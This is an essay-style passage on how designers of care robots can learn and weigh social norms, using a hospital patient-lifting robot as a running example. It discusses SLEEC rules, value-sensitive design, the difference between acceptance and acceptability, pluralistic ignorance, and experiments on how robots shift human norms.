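The fairest test of premise 4 would be a forecasting contest. Nurses, patients, sociologists, ethicists and engineers would each predict how onlookers will judge ten versions of the lift. Researchers would then show onlookers the lifts and see whose predictions were most accurate. Without such results, the claim that norm experts predict better is plausible but unproven.

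The weaker claim, that close contact with a setting reveals things engineers wouldn't have thought to ask about, has more support. *Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On* describes a plan for a robot that would bring water to residents of a Danish care home and encourage them to drink, since people can lose their sense of thirst as they age. An observer then spent 24 hours in the home and found that every five or six residents had two caregivers on the early shift and two on the late shift, who knew them well enough to anticipate what each would like to drink. A survey about the robot's voice or the size of its cups would not have shown that the robot had to compete with caregivers who knew the residents this well.

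### Whether surveys or data could do the job

An engineer can run a good survey without a sociologist. In Malle and colleagues' method, for instance, people list norms freely, so she doesn't have to think of the curtain herself. Surveys also measure how common a view is better than any expert can, since no nurse can say what share of visitors would object to a lift. But approval in a survey doesn't make an unlawful recording lawful or show that a popular practice is justified.

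Robots can also learn directly from people. Dana and colleagues describe people labeling large collections of examples beforehand or correcting the robot while it works. They add that collecting new data is expensive and that what a robot learns in one setting may not carry over to another. Both methods still need norm experts, because somebody has to label the lift as rude or correct the robot in the middle of it. A nurse who does this is acting as a norm expert but never gets to explain her reasons. If the team instead pays strangers to label examples, it learns those strangers' norms. Correcting the robot during use also means that each mistake happens to a patient.

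So the conclusion should be a little weaker than step 5. A design team needs what norm experts know, but an engineer who spent a month on the ward with a good method could learn much of it and become something of a norm expert herself, though she would still need a lawyer for legal questions.

### What each expert knows

Suppose the robot asks "Shall I lift you now?" and the patient says nothing. The designers have to decide what it does next, and each kind of expert could help with a different part of that decision:

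- The nurse knows what silence usually means. Patients who are deaf, asleep or annoyed all say nothing, and she can tell them apart by looking. She also knows what the staff will really do at seven in the morning, when they are in a hurry.
- The patient knows what it is like to lie there while a machine asks. She might say that she was getting her breath back, or that she didn't want to seem difficult.
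- The sociologist or anthropologist compares what people do with what they say. After watching 50 lifts by hand, she might report that nurses say "Ready?" with their arms already under the patient, so patients have learned that the question needs no answer. A robot that waited for one would puzzle them.
- The ethicist asks whether silence should count as consent even if the whole ward treats it that way. She deals with acceptability, and she may know nothing about the ward.
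- The lawyer says what the hospital must do whatever anybody thinks. Designers might want the robot to read the patient's face when she doesn't answer. Townsend and colleagues pointed out, with the draft of the European Union's AI Act in mind, that a system which detects emotions may bring a legal duty to tell the person about it.

The experts may interpret even a single word differently. Townsend and colleagues give five examples of how a robot could respect "dignity" in adult care: it could call people by their preferred title (social), keep their personal information confidential (legal), let them make their own tea if they want to (ethical), leave doors open so that they can move about (empathetic), and help them with religious clothing (cultural). An engineer told only to "respect the patient's dignity" might think of only one of these.

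### Starting from the care practice

Van Wynsberghe's care-centred value-sensitive design starts with the work people already do. In *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, Vetter, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues (2024) summarize it as examining the context, the care practice, the people involved, the type of robot, and van Wynsberghe's four care values, such as attentiveness. For the lift, the ethicist would first ask nurses and patients how nurses on this ward get a patient up and where each value shows in that work. The team would then propose a robot and work out how it affects each value, as van Wynsberghe did when she compared the hoist with the exoskeleton.

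Twelve years after van Wynsberghe introduced the method, Vetter and colleagues wrote that they knew of no empirical study that had followed it, so they tried it in Austria, in a care home and with care workers who visit people at home. Researchers first accompanied seven care workers for four to eight hours each. They then interviewed six of them, who tended to say that good care depended on the person and the task. The researchers therefore also held three workshops, in each of which one care worker and one resident used a set of cards to discuss good care. Ten people took part in the interviews and workshops.

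Vetter and colleagues kept most of the method but let participants name their own values. One of the five themes they developed was how care workers look after themselves. This theme doesn't clearly fit under any of van Wynsberghe's four values, but it includes nurses' back pain, which is a main reason for buying a lifting robot. A team that had brought only the four values to the interviews might have overlooked it.

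The study had only ten participants, all women. Only three were residents, and none had moderate or severe dementia. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that the results mostly reflect the care workers' views. They then wrote six short stories about imagined robots to show designers the tensions a robot could cause. An engineer would learn a lot from such stories, but she would still have to decide design details such as how fast the robot's arms should move.

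That last step is the subject of *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, the Delft thesis by Nicolas Landuyt, who worked inside a commercial robotics company on software that steers a TIAGo robot around people. Landuyt argues that engineers mostly have the will to build care values into robots but lack the skill, meaning practical tools for turning a word like "attentiveness" into something a robot can do. Interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers showed that the two groups understood the same care values differently. Van Wynsberghe's framework also did not cover the stage at which engineers write the software.

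The thesis offers a tool for each problem. The first is a hierarchy that links care values to technical constraints. For the lift, a team might go from "attentiveness" to "the robot notices whether she has answered", and then to "it waits at least four seconds and does not move its arms meanwhile". The second is a procedure for recording technical trade-offs as ethical decisions. Suppose an engineer sets the waiting time to two seconds because that is the software's default. This determines whether a slow speaker has time to say no, although nobody would call it an ethical decision. If the engineer has to write down a reason for the number, somebody can question it.

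Participating engineers said that the tools helped them put what they already knew into a more formal process. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one company and concerns a robot that moves around people without lifting them, and the person who designed the tools also studied them. The company had welcomed a researcher examining how it dealt with care values, so it probably had more moral will than most. The thesis makes a good case that moral will isn't enough, but it can't show that other companies have it.

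### Experts in the team throughout

Johanna Seibt's integrative social robotics requires more from everybody. *Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On* sets out five principles, which a team designing the lift would apply roughly like this:

1. It treats the interaction as its product. The team is designing the event in which a woman gets out of bed with a robot's help, and the robot is only a part of that.
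2. It includes experts from every relevant discipline from the first day to the last, so the ethicist doesn't arrive at the end to approve a finished machine.
3. It describes the interaction from several points of view: how each party understands it, and what society's norms say each of them should do.
4. It tests the interaction in its real context and makes frequent small corrections.
5. It puts values before usefulness. Robots may do only what humans should do but can't.

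The third principle brings bystanders into the method. Seibt and her co-authors see a weakness in methods that consult only users, because an interaction can satisfy the people directly involved and still be wrong by society's standards. The patient may think she is accepting help while her neighbour thinks a machine is hauling her about, and the team would have to address both descriptions.

Whether a lifting robot passes the fifth principle depends on what "can't" means. Nurses lift patients every day, but they can't do it for years without hurting their backs, so a robot that does the lifting for them seems to pass. But a hospital could also say that its nurses can't lift everyone because there are too few of them, and the hospital may have caused that shortage. If "can't" covers every shortage, almost any robot passes. Seibt and her co-authors admit that the principle is far from clear-cut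 and say that its purpose is to start a debate.

The full version takes a lot of resources, and a group of 15 to 26 people has been trying it out. The Danish care-home project tested a lighter version, in which experts from several fields discussed the planned robots during and after a conference workshop. The team judged that even this brief exercise added something to ordinary user-centred design. Seibt was on that team, so someone outside it should repeat the test.

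### From a nurse's sentence to a rule

SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. A SLEEC rule tells a robot how to respond in a particular situation, and the method for writing such rules comes from Townsend and colleagues, who developed it around a robot that helps people get dressed at home. It has five stages:

1. The team lists the principles that matter for this robot, such as privacy and autonomy.
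2. It finds a practical stand-in for each principle, matches it to something the robot can sense or do, and writes a first rule.
3. It asks users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and others what worries them about the rule.
4. It looks for conflicts between principles and resolves them if it can.
5. It adds exceptions to the rule, each beginning with "unless", and goes back to stage 3 until nobody raises anything new.

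One initial rule for the dressing robot was to open the curtains when the user tells it to. This respects her autonomy, but opening them while she is half-dressed exposes her to people on the street, so the rule needs an exception.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, build this into a longer process in which software checks the rules for mistakes and then checks the robot's design against the rules. Their example is a home-care robot with these two rules, among others:

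- When the smoke alarm goes off, call for emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call for emergency support within four minutes, unless she doesn't agree to it, in which case don't call for four minutes.

The rules conflict, though each looks sensible, if she falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The robot must then call by the third minute and mustn't call until the fourth. The checking software finds this contradiction. It also finds that the robot would treat her as if she had refused help when she is unconscious, because she can't agree to anything.

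Calinescu and colleagues repair the second rule by applying the ban on calling only if the person is responsive, and by shortening it to one minute. The shorter ban removes the contradiction, but a fully conscious woman who says she doesn't want an ambulance now has her refusal protected for one minute instead of four, even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have left her the full four minutes. Software can find a contradiction, but choosing how to remove it is a moral decision, and an engineer working alone could make that choice without noticing that it is a moral one. Calinescu and colleagues say the team should resolve such problems with the people concerned.

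For the lift, a nurse might say, "We never get anybody up with the curtain open." The principle is privacy, and its stand-in is a closed curtain, which a sensor on the rail can detect. In the style of the SLEEC language, a first rule would be:

when LiftRequested then StartLift within 1 minute, unless (not curtainClosed) then AskForCurtain

The team then shows the rule to other people. A patient asks what happens if she is sliding off the mattress while the robot asks for the curtain. An anthropologist has noticed that the single rooms have no curtains, so the robot would keep asking for one there and never lift anybody. This resembles the mistake about the unconscious person, because the rule stops the robot from doing something it is there to do.

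To fix the problem with single rooms, the robot has to know whether anybody can see the patient. A camera could tell it, but Calinescu and colleagues warn that a camera raises questions about the privacy of bystanders as well as users, and here it would film the woman in the second bed in order to protect the woman in the first. It is simpler to have the nurse press a button when the patient has enough privacy. She can also press it with the daughter inside the curtain, if that is what the patient wants. The revised rule is:

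when LiftRequested then StartLift within 1 minute, unless (not privacyConfirmed) then AskNurse, unless patientSlipping then StartLift within 2 seconds

If both exceptions apply, the last one takes priority, so the robot catches the patient first. The team can now test the rule by having software search a model of the robot for any sequence of events in which a lift starts when the nurse hasn't pressed the button and the patient isn't slipping. The software prints any such sequence it finds. In the home-care example, a similar search found a design in which the robot finished fetching ingredients for dinner before it dealt with a fall, and so called for help too late.

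A robot that passes this test will wait for the button, but it won't detect whether the curtain is closed. A nurse with 12 patients to get up may press the button out of habit, and somebody has to watch the ward to find out whether that happens. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) also explains that SLEEC rules cover only how a robot responds to conditions it meets, not its overall goals. The rules can make the robot lift patients more considerately, but they can't settle whether the ward should have it. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates such rules into logic that ready-made software can process, likewise says that the whole system still needs an ethical review.

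Calinescu and colleagues would stop the project if a stage fails permanently, for example because the people concerned can't agree on the rules, and they count a cancelled robot as a good result. Accepting that result would be much harder for a company that has already paid for the arms than for a university, and this is one more reason to hear from the nurse early.

### What developers do now

Tanqueray and Larsson studied the norms that guide robot developers in practice. Tanqueray spent a week observing the online 2021 HRI conference and interviewed three developers. When she asked which laws or guidelines informed their designs, they knew of none except the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One joked that his robot had a button because of the law, but he didn't know what the button was for. Another complained that roboticists, engineers and computer scientists always discussed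 these things among themselves and needed more lawyers. The third compared herself to a doctor, but without the strict rules doctors have to guide them.

Developers looked mainly to one another for ideas. This made the field friendly and quick to share methods, but it also means one team's guess about what people want can spread to many robots. A speaker at the conference warned colleagues to be more critical before adopting each other's solutions. However, a team designing robots for children in hospital had asked medical staff what they needed and the children what they thought. The study is now five years old and included only three interviews, too few to show which approach is more common.

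At the same conference, a team of roboticists reported that BS 8611, the British standard for ethical robot design, didn't fit how roboticists work or what users consider an ethical robot. A new edition followed in 2023. IEEE 7000, from 2021, describes a process for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system. Calinescu and colleagues treat such documents as a starting point, because general principles don't specify what a particular robot should do.

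A hospital shouldn't assume that a robot suits bystanders just because it was built to these standards or to a safety standard such as ISO 13482. It should ask the manufacturer which edition it followed and what it did under that edition for people who don't use the robot. A useful answer would describe a specific step, such as testing the noise of the motors with somebody in the next bed, rather than only cite a certificate.

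Engineers who can't consult an ethicist can at least consult a list of ethical concerns. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) presents the HRI Value Compass, a free web tool to help researchers spot the values at stake in a design. The initial list came from 43 papers, and two focus groups of experts in the ethics of technology then reviewed it. It includes the worries that a robot may invade bystanders' privacy and that people may find it humiliating to deal with one. Both apply to the lift, and an engineer could read them in a few minutes.

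The tool has an important gap for this case because Abbo and colleagues' review left out papers on physical assistive technologies, the kind of research most relevant to a robot that picks people up. The 43 papers also came from North America and Western Europe. And a list of values doesn't contain a ward's norms. Seeing "privacy" on the list might prompt an engineer to think about the second patient, but she would still have to find out about the curtain.

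Collaboration can be difficult even when all the relevant experts take part. According to Calinescu and colleagues, people without technical training often ask for things that robots can't do, while engineers miss the finer points of a norm. For example, an ethicist may want the robot to lift a patient only if the patient "genuinely" consents, which no sensor can detect. An engineer may then offer a microphone that recognizes the word "yes" and consider the requirement met. A nurse could tell them both that some patients say yes to everything, so the word alone doesn't establish genuine consent.

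### Choosing norms for other people

Suppose a nurse, a patient, an anthropologist, an ethicist and a lawyer agree on 30 rules for a robot, and it follows every one when it lifts a woman who had no say in them. Some philosophers object that this is paternalism, because a chosen few have decided what is good for other people and built a machine that holds them to it. In the liberal tradition, adults may live as they like if they don't harm anyone, even if others think their choices are foolish.

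One example is a robot that ignores commands containing swear words. Its designers may sincerely believe that people should be polite, but its users never agreed to let a machine enforce politeness. The rule would also be dangerous on a hospital ward, where a patient whose hip hurts while the robot is lifting them may swear when telling it to stop.

Defenders of expert involvement can reply that somebody always chooses. If no expert helps to set the waiting time, an engineer sets it or leaves it at the software's default. Tanqueray and Larsson similarly say that developers take positions on norms whether they want to or not. This is true, and it shows that experts don't create the problem, but not that they solve it, because a patient who dislikes a rule is no freer when five people chose it instead of one.

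Townsend and colleagues rely on consultation because they think talking to the people concerned gives the rules legitimacy, even if some disagreement remains. They think handing a moral dispute to a machine would only make people argue about the machine. Consultation helps, especially if it includes patients who have been lifted and have nothing to gain from the robot's success. But future patients can't take part, and somebody still has to decide whom to invite.

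A better reply is to let people waive the norms that exist to protect them. For example, the robot asks before it lifts a patient so that she isn't startled. If she tires of the question, she should be able to turn it off, and a panel of experts has no good reason to stop her. But she shouldn't be able to waive a norm that protects someone else, such as keeping the robot quiet at night so that her neighbour can sleep. The liberal principle behind the objection makes the same distinction, since it lets people run their own lives only as far as they don't harm others.

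The curtain belongs partly to both groups. It keeps others from seeing the patient and spares her neighbour from having to watch. A patient who hates being shut in could reasonably ask to leave it open, and the nurse could then offer to draw the neighbour's curtain instead. A rule that made the robot refuse her request would be paternalistic towards the patient and unnecessary for protecting her neighbour.

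Some patients are too confused to waive anything, so somebody has to choose for them. A nurse or relative who knows the patient will usually choose better than strangers who wrote a rule two years earlier, so the experts' rules should let that person change the robot's settings. But engineers have to test every combination of settings, so a team can offer only a few, and patients are the right people to ask which ones they would use.

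## When a community's norms are a poor guide

A community can approve of a robot's actions when they are unacceptable, or disapprove when they are acceptable. This is true even if a team has found out a ward's norms, given patients the most say, and programmed the robot accordingly. The team might still be tempted to infer that the robot's actions are acceptable from the community's approval, because surveys and trials can measure approval.

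On one ward, nearly all the nurses, relatives and patients without dementia agree that the robot needn't ask patients with dementia before it lifts them, because questions would only confuse them. The survey that recorded this agreement probably left out one woman with dementia who can follow a short question. If the robot asked her, she would say that she wants another hour's sleep, but it lifts her at half past six without asking. The ward has wronged her by following a norm that almost all of its members support.

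In a nursing home, a married couple in their eighties share a room, and neither can get out of bed alone. The wife asks the robot to lift her into her husband's bed for the afternoon. He is delighted, and they ask the nurse to shut the door. Most of the staff and the other residents think this is unseemly at their age, but none of them can say whom it harms. The staff may dislike knowing about it, and that is a reason to knock before going in, but it doesn't give them a say in how the couple spend the afternoon.

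### What acceptance leaves out

The philosopher Behnam Taebi studies this gap between acceptance and acceptability in risky technologies such as nuclear power. *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (Taebi, 2016) describes several ways people can accept something that is still objectionable.

In Louisiana, a company planning a uranium enrichment plant asked local communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility". Communities did so, but the company had not told them about the plant's radiological risks or given them any figures for its likely effects. It had also consulted people living farther away but not those right beside the proposed sites. A hospital could make the same mistakes if it asked patients to approve a robot without telling them how often the robot had dropped a test dummy, and if it surveyed visitors in the lobby but not the person in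 the next bed.

People can also accept a risk for a bad reason. Paying a community to host a dangerous plant may be fair, since others get most of the benefit, but the payment can become a bribe. If a hospital offered a private room to every patient who agreed to the robot, acceptance would rise sharply, because some patients would agree to almost anything to get one.

Better consultation can fix missing information or unequal power, but it can't include everyone. Taebi's example is nuclear waste, which will affect people who haven't been born yet. Similarly, nurses who stop lifting patients by hand may lose the skill, so a patient admitted in ten years might find no nurse able to lift her by hand, yet she can't take part in this year's survey. *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, which studied three projects for turning used water into drinking water, likewise concluded that even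 an ideal participation strategy doesn't ensure ethical acceptability.

Taebi also criticizes ethicists who assess a technology without asking the people it affects. Those people have a right to know about the risks and to have a say, although giving each of them a veto would stop most engineering projects. They hold different values, which a democracy has to respect. They also know the place, and their fear or anger may point to a moral problem that outsiders have missed.

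### Making judgements and principles fit

Taebi uses wide reflective equilibrium, a method from the political philosopher John Rawls, to connect acceptance with acceptability. Participants go back and forth between moral theories, general principles, and their considered judgements about particular cases, revising all three until they fit together or until it is clear why they can't.

For the woman with dementia, it could work like this:

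1. The ward's judgement is that the robot needn't ask patients with dementia.
2. The same people accept the principle that one asks before touching somebody who can answer.
3. A theory based on autonomy supports the principle. A theory based on welfare mostly does too, because unexpected handling frightens people, but it also takes seriously the nurses' report that questions upset some patients.
4. The judgement fits the principle only if no patient with dementia can answer, which is false. So the ward limits its judgement to patients who can't answer, and adds to the principle that a nod or a push of the hand counts as an answer.

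The nurses' opinion affected the result here but did not decide it. In the couple's case, people would look for a principle behind "unseemly" and probably find only that they would rather not see it. The closed door already keeps them from seeing it.

Taebi would like people to answer without knowing whether the waste will end up in their own country. Since that is hardly possible, he suggests that they answer as if it will end up there, though this may make them very cautious. The hospital could ask relatives to answer as if they were the ones with dementia.

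Taebi builds on the work of another philosopher, Ibo van de Poel, but relates acceptance and acceptability differently. According to Taebi, Van de Poel thinks acceptance fits principles and theories to the judgements people already have, while acceptability also examines those judgements. Taebi treats the two ideas as separate, placing acceptance in judgements about cases and acceptability in moral theory, and connects them through principles. Van de Poel's account seems to describe the dementia case better, since the mistake was in the judgement itself.

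The method depends on people being willing to reconsider, and it may also end in disagreement. Taebi says that its use for this purpose still needs empirical testing. Where several answers are defensible, he suggests that, other things being equal, the best is the one supported by the people who bear the risk. For a lift, those are mainly the patients.

### Whose norms the robot follows

Two philosophers of technology have listed seven problems with robots that comply with norms. Six of them, all except paternalism, help explain how a careful team can end up with a bad norm.

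A robot's norms tend to be biased towards those of the people who write them down, who may not know that other groups have different ones. Between people, such ignorance often causes only embarrassment, as when a British visitor to the Netherlands holds out a hand to a woman who was leaning in for three kisses. The harm is worse when a machine enforces the norm. A receptionist robot in a western European office might ask every visitor to uncover their face, because the people who chose its rules expect others to take off scarves and sunglasses indoors. A Muslim woman who covers her face would have good reason to feel insulted. On the ward, the team might decide that whichever nurse is free supervises the lift. Some women won't want a man there while they are in a nightgown, and a team without any such women could easily overlook this.

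Letting everyone vote on a robot's norms leads to the tyranny of the majority. If 51 per cent want a rule, the other 49 per cent will think the robot behaves wrongly. The team could require a much larger majority, but then mostly old, familiar norms would pass. Some of those are what John Stuart Mill called dead dogma, ideas that survive because nobody questions them. White Americans generally supported racial segregation for much of the country's history, so a robot programmed by vote in those years would have helped to enforce it.

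### Norms people keep without wanting them

A community can appear to support a norm that most of its members privately reject. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. Each person follows the norm, sees others following it, concludes that they believe in it, and keeps quiet. In the 1990s, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many students who disliked heavy drinking thought they were unusual and drank to avoid losing their friends. In the 1970s, Hubert O'Gorman found that white Americans overestimated how many other white people wanted strict segregation, by then a minority view.

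Suppose the night nurses get patients up before seven because each thinks the day staff would otherwise call her lazy, but the day staff would prefer to find the patients asleep. A robot that learns by watching the nurses will also get patients up early. Once a robot does this every morning, the practice looks like hospital policy, and a nurse who doubts it has even more reason to think she is alone.

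Some ways of measuring norms would miss this. Krupka and Weber's method pays people for giving the most common answer, so it would show strong support for the early lift. The team also has to ask each nurse anonymously what she herself thinks. If 15 of 60 nurses favour the early lift but the average nurse guesses that 45 do, the norm rests on a mistaken belief about what other nurses think.

Sometimes people know they all want to drop a norm and still follow it, because changing takes effort and may annoy somebody. The sociologist Allan Johnson called such norms paths of least resistance. The staff of a company may sincerely believe in treating men and women equally, yet listen less carefully when a woman gives instructions. Asked to help design a robot, they might suggest a male voice for giving orders and a female one for helping people. If the designers follow this advice, the robot reinforces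 a norm the staff want to drop. If they don't, some staff may find the robot irritating without realizing why.

Nurses may agree that they should ask patients before lifting them and wait for an answer, and then not wait when they are running late. Waiting takes a robot no effort, and it doesn't fear a colleague's disapproval, so designers can have it do what the nurses think is right instead of what they do in a rush. But the ward then has to allow for the extra time, or the nurses will look for a way to skip the question.

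### Norms that change

Norms can also become outdated. In early 2020 Europeans gave up shaking hands within weeks, and a robot that kept offering its hand would have seemed reckless. At first, a change in a norm looks just like a breach of it. When Steve Jobs and Mark Zuckerberg wore casual clothes to work, nobody could yet tell whether they were breaking the dress code or ending it. A robot may therefore keep to an outdated norm for too long or abandon one that people still follow. Engineers who train robots on text face the same problem, since children's stories from 20 years ago may teach the robots old ideas about parenting.

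Finally, existing norms can be a poor guide because technology itself changes them. Voice assistants work best with blunt commands, and some regular users start to talk to people the same way. More than half of the users in a 2019 YouGov survey said they were rude to their assistants. A robot can change norms even if it follows every existing one, because people have to adapt to what it can't do. For example, patients would have to remember not to ask a nurse-like robot for more painkillers, and nurses would have to keep reminding them.

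The lifting robot is most likely to change how people see patients who refuse it. In its first month, a patient who wants a nurse to lift her is making an ordinary request. Two years later, when everybody else uses the machine, a patient who asks for the same thing may seem fussy, and the nurse may sigh. The hospital's figures would show growing acceptance, but the robot's presence would have helped produce it. High acceptance after two years is therefore weak evidence that the hospital was right to buy the robot.

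### Whether the remedies would work

The two philosophers suggest several remedies, though they concede that technical means alone can't solve many of the problems. Engineers could keep retraining the robot on current material. They could hold focus groups in which people discuss whether they really endorse a norm, and involve marginalized groups in the design. They could also learn from political theorists, who have long thought about how to protect minorities.

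Continual retraining helps with outdated norms but makes some of the other problems worse, because the robot learns what people do, whether or not they endorse it. Suppose nurses forget to close the curtain in one lift out of ten. At 40 lifts a day, that is four breaches a day, so a robot that dropped a rule after 20 breaches would drop this one within a week. A higher threshold would delay this, but the robot still couldn't distinguish nurses who had changed their minds from nurses who were just busy. It would be safer for the software to report the open curtains and let people decide whether to change the rule.

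Focus groups seem a poor first step for uncovering pluralistic ignorance. A nurse who keeps quiet because she fears her colleagues' opinion is unlikely to speak up in front of six of them. An anonymous survey should come first. The group could then discuss the results, and a nurse who learns that 45 of her 60 colleagues agree with her has much less to fear.

Including marginalized people is probably the best remedy for bias, since one woman who doesn't want a male nurse present can quickly point out the problem. But the others can still outvote her, so she also needs a right that doesn't depend on the vote, such as choosing who supervises her lift whenever the ward has somebody else available. The idea of such a right comes from political theory, and it may be the most useful remedy even though it is the least technical.

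### What people learn from robots

Some experimental evidence suggests that robots change norms, and one way they do so is through what they say. When a command is ambiguous, a robot's software often asks what the speaker meant before checking whether the command is permissible. For example, a robot told to punch Sean might ask which Sean the speaker means. The question implies that the robot would punch him, even if it never does.

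In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) tested the effect of such questions on 58 Americans. Participants watched a video of a person and the humanoid robot Pepper talking about an experiment running on a laboratory computer, then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7. Next, half of them saw the person tell Pepper to inspect the computer, and the other half saw the person tell it to knock the computer over. Both times, Pepper asked whether the person meant the computer on the left or the one on the right.

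At first, participants clearly thought it was wrong to knock over a computer. After the second video, those who had heard the destructive command became more permissive about it. Their shift was about one standard deviation larger than the other participants', a large effect. They also thought the robot found it more permissible.

The robot's question may not have caused this. Jackson and Williams point out that the human's command alone might have done it, or that people might have got used to the idea. To find out, researchers would need a group that heard the command and then saw the robot refuse or stay silent. The ratings also came straight after the video, so they don't show whether the effect lasts or changes what people do.

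Suppose a tired nurse says "just drag her into the chair", and the robot asks, "The patient in bed one or bed two?" Both patients have now heard it treat dragging as a normal job. Preventing this is worth the small effort. The software should check whether the command is acceptable before asking which patient the nurse means, and the robot could then reply that it can lift a patient but won't drag one.

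People may also learn norms by watching what robots do. Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?*, showed 210 Americans simulated street scenes set in 2050, in which helping meant warning of an oncoming car, reporting a closed road, or picking up misplaced trash. One group saw people helping delivery robots, another saw robots helping people, and a third saw people helping each other. Participants rated whether one ought to help on a scale from −10 (prohibited) through 0 (allowed) to 10 (required).

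Among participants who watched people help robots, the average belief that people should do so rose from 3.19 to 4.72. All participants then rated how obligated they themselves were to help in similar scenes.

| What participants had watched | Obligation to help a robot | Obligation to help a person |
|---|---|---|
| Robots helping people | 4.31 | 4.51 |
| People helping robots | 2.23 | 4.58 |
| People helping people | 1.58 | 4.49 |

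People felt most obliged to help robots after seeing robots help people, which Chi and colleagues attribute to reciprocity. The experiment had no comparison group that watched scenes without any helping, so some of the initial rise in felt obligation may come from answering the same question twice. The researchers also don't know whether anyone would behave differently on a real street.

Three of the four researchers work for Honda's research institute, and they present the method as a way to encourage people to help delivery robots. That may be harmless, but a company could use it to teach the public a norm that saves the company money and later cite the public's approval. A hospital patient who has seen the robot help all week might feel ungrateful refusing it.

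A robot's good behaviour doesn't always improve people's behaviour. In a Japanese study by Maeda and colleagues, people were less inclined to litter after watching a person clean up, but felt less guilty about littering after watching a robot do it. If a robot reliably gets a hospital patient up each morning, her relatives might similarly feel less guilty about not coming to help. The comparison is speculative, but the hospital could check it by counting visits.

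### Robots that break a norm on purpose

If robots influence norms anyway, designers might use that influence to weaken a bad one. A 2019 UNESCO report criticized assistants with female voices that had no adequate reply to abuse, because they spread the idea that women put up with it. Katie Winkle and her colleagues have tested robots that answer back.

*Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms* (Winkle, Melsión and colleagues, 2021) tested Swedish schoolchildren's reactions to a female-presenting robot that received a sexist insult. Girls found the robot more credible when it replied than when it refused to engage, and boys showed less gender bias when the reply was a reasoned one. *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse* (Winkle, Jackson and colleagues) repeated the experiment online with adults at universities (82 in Sweden, 66 in the United States and 77 in Japan).

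In the video, a robot called Sara encourages two young people to study robotics and says it would like to work with more girls. The young man swears at it and says girls belong in the kitchen. Each participant then saw Sara either decline to respond, give a reason ("gender balanced teams make better robots"), or call the young man an idiot and say it wouldn't want to work with him anyway.

Participants found Sara more credible when it gave a reason than when it declined to respond, and this didn't appear to depend on their country or gender. The evidence on the insult was inconclusive. None of the replies noticeably changed participants' gender bias, so the encouraging result with Swedish boys did not carry over to adults. This is not very surprising, since a single short video is unlikely to change such a bias.

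The researchers also asked people which of four responses Sara should give to such behaviour. The table shows how many chose an empathetic reply, with or without an apology.

| Country | Empathy without apology: men | Empathy without apology: women | Empathy with apology: men | Empathy with apology: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 55% | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| United States | 63% | 82% | 8% | 0% |
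| Japan | 43% | 57% | 29% | 24% |

Hitting back verbally was the second most popular choice in Sweden and the United States, but the least popular in Japan. Participants couldn't choose a reply that gave a reason, although that kind of reply had done best in the videos. An earlier Korean study by Chin and colleagues had favoured empathetic replies, nearly all of them apologetic, because they seemed to make the abuser feel most guilty. An apology may therefore work best on the abuser while teaching bystanders that women should apologise when they are insulted.

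Sara upholds the norm that people shouldn't abuse each other, and in doing so breaks the norm that a female-sounding machine should stay meek. This makes the robot easier to defend than one that followed only its designers' taste. But the results measure acceptance, so they can't show that answering back is right. If Sara had lost credibility by answering back, the argument about what people learn when a robot stays silent would still hold, and designers would have to weigh it against that loss.

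Mott (2024), in *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*, studied how people judge robots that respond to unethical commands or offensive language. Participants worried that a bad response could harm bystanders or misplace blame. Some also raised concerns about surveillance, because a robot must be listening to object to an insult. Mott recommends that roboticists put these ethical concerns before the question of which response is most appropriate.

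All of these worries apply on a hospital ward. If a patient insults the nurse while the robot is lifting him, a sharp reply from the robot could frighten him, and he may be too confused to know what he said. The robot should finish the lift and leave any reply to the nurse or her manager.

### The case for following the norm anyway

Norms make behaviour predictable. The patient in the second bed can relax if she knows that nobody will be moved until the curtain is closed. If designers drop a norm because they think they know better, the people around the robot no longer know what to expect, which can be dangerous when the robot lifts people.

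Predictability is a good reason to avoid sudden or erratic changes, but a weaker reason to keep a particular norm. Once people have learned how a robot behaves, one that always asks patients with dementia is as predictable as one that never does. The hospital can tell staff and visitors about the change beforehand.

A stronger defence of following a community's norm is that a designer who overrides it also imposes values. The people who decide that a ward's norm about dementia is wrong have no special claim to be right, and they don't have to live there. Their mistakes can also spread further than a nurse's. If a nurse defies a bad custom, her colleagues can argue with her the same day, but a company's decision may reach 500 hospitals in one software update, and the people there may have nobody to argue with.

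Following the norm is a choice too, but the objection is still a reason to presume in favour of the norm and to require anyone who wants to override it to explain why. "This patient can answer, and you are not letting her" is such an explanation, unlike "Our values are more modern", because it identifies the person wronged and anyone on the ward can check it. The designers should also publish the change so that people on the ward can object.

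### What this decides about the lift

Some choices no longer depend on the survey. The robot should ask every patient who can answer in any form, no matter how many people think it needn't. It should lift the wife into her husband's bed if both want it and the lift is safe. Patients who choose to be lifted by a person shouldn't have to justify it, and the hospital should check from time to time whether patients still feel free to ask for this. The software shouldn't change its rules just because it has recorded nurses breaking them.

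For many other choices, the ward's norm is a good guide because no option wrongs anybody. The robot may say "good morning" or not, use first names or surnames by default, and start with the bed by the door or the one by the window. Designers who overrode the ward on such matters would annoy people without benefiting anyone.

The hardest cases are unresolved. Suppose a robot is trying to lift a patient who can't understand any question and pushes its arms away, but who will get pressure sores if she stays in bed. Lifting her overrides the only answer she can give, and leaving her there harms her. The ward may have a firm norm about this, but that doesn't make the norm right, and moral theories disagree about how much her resistance should count. When she resists, the robot should stop and call a nurse, who can try again in ten minutes or find out whether something hurts.
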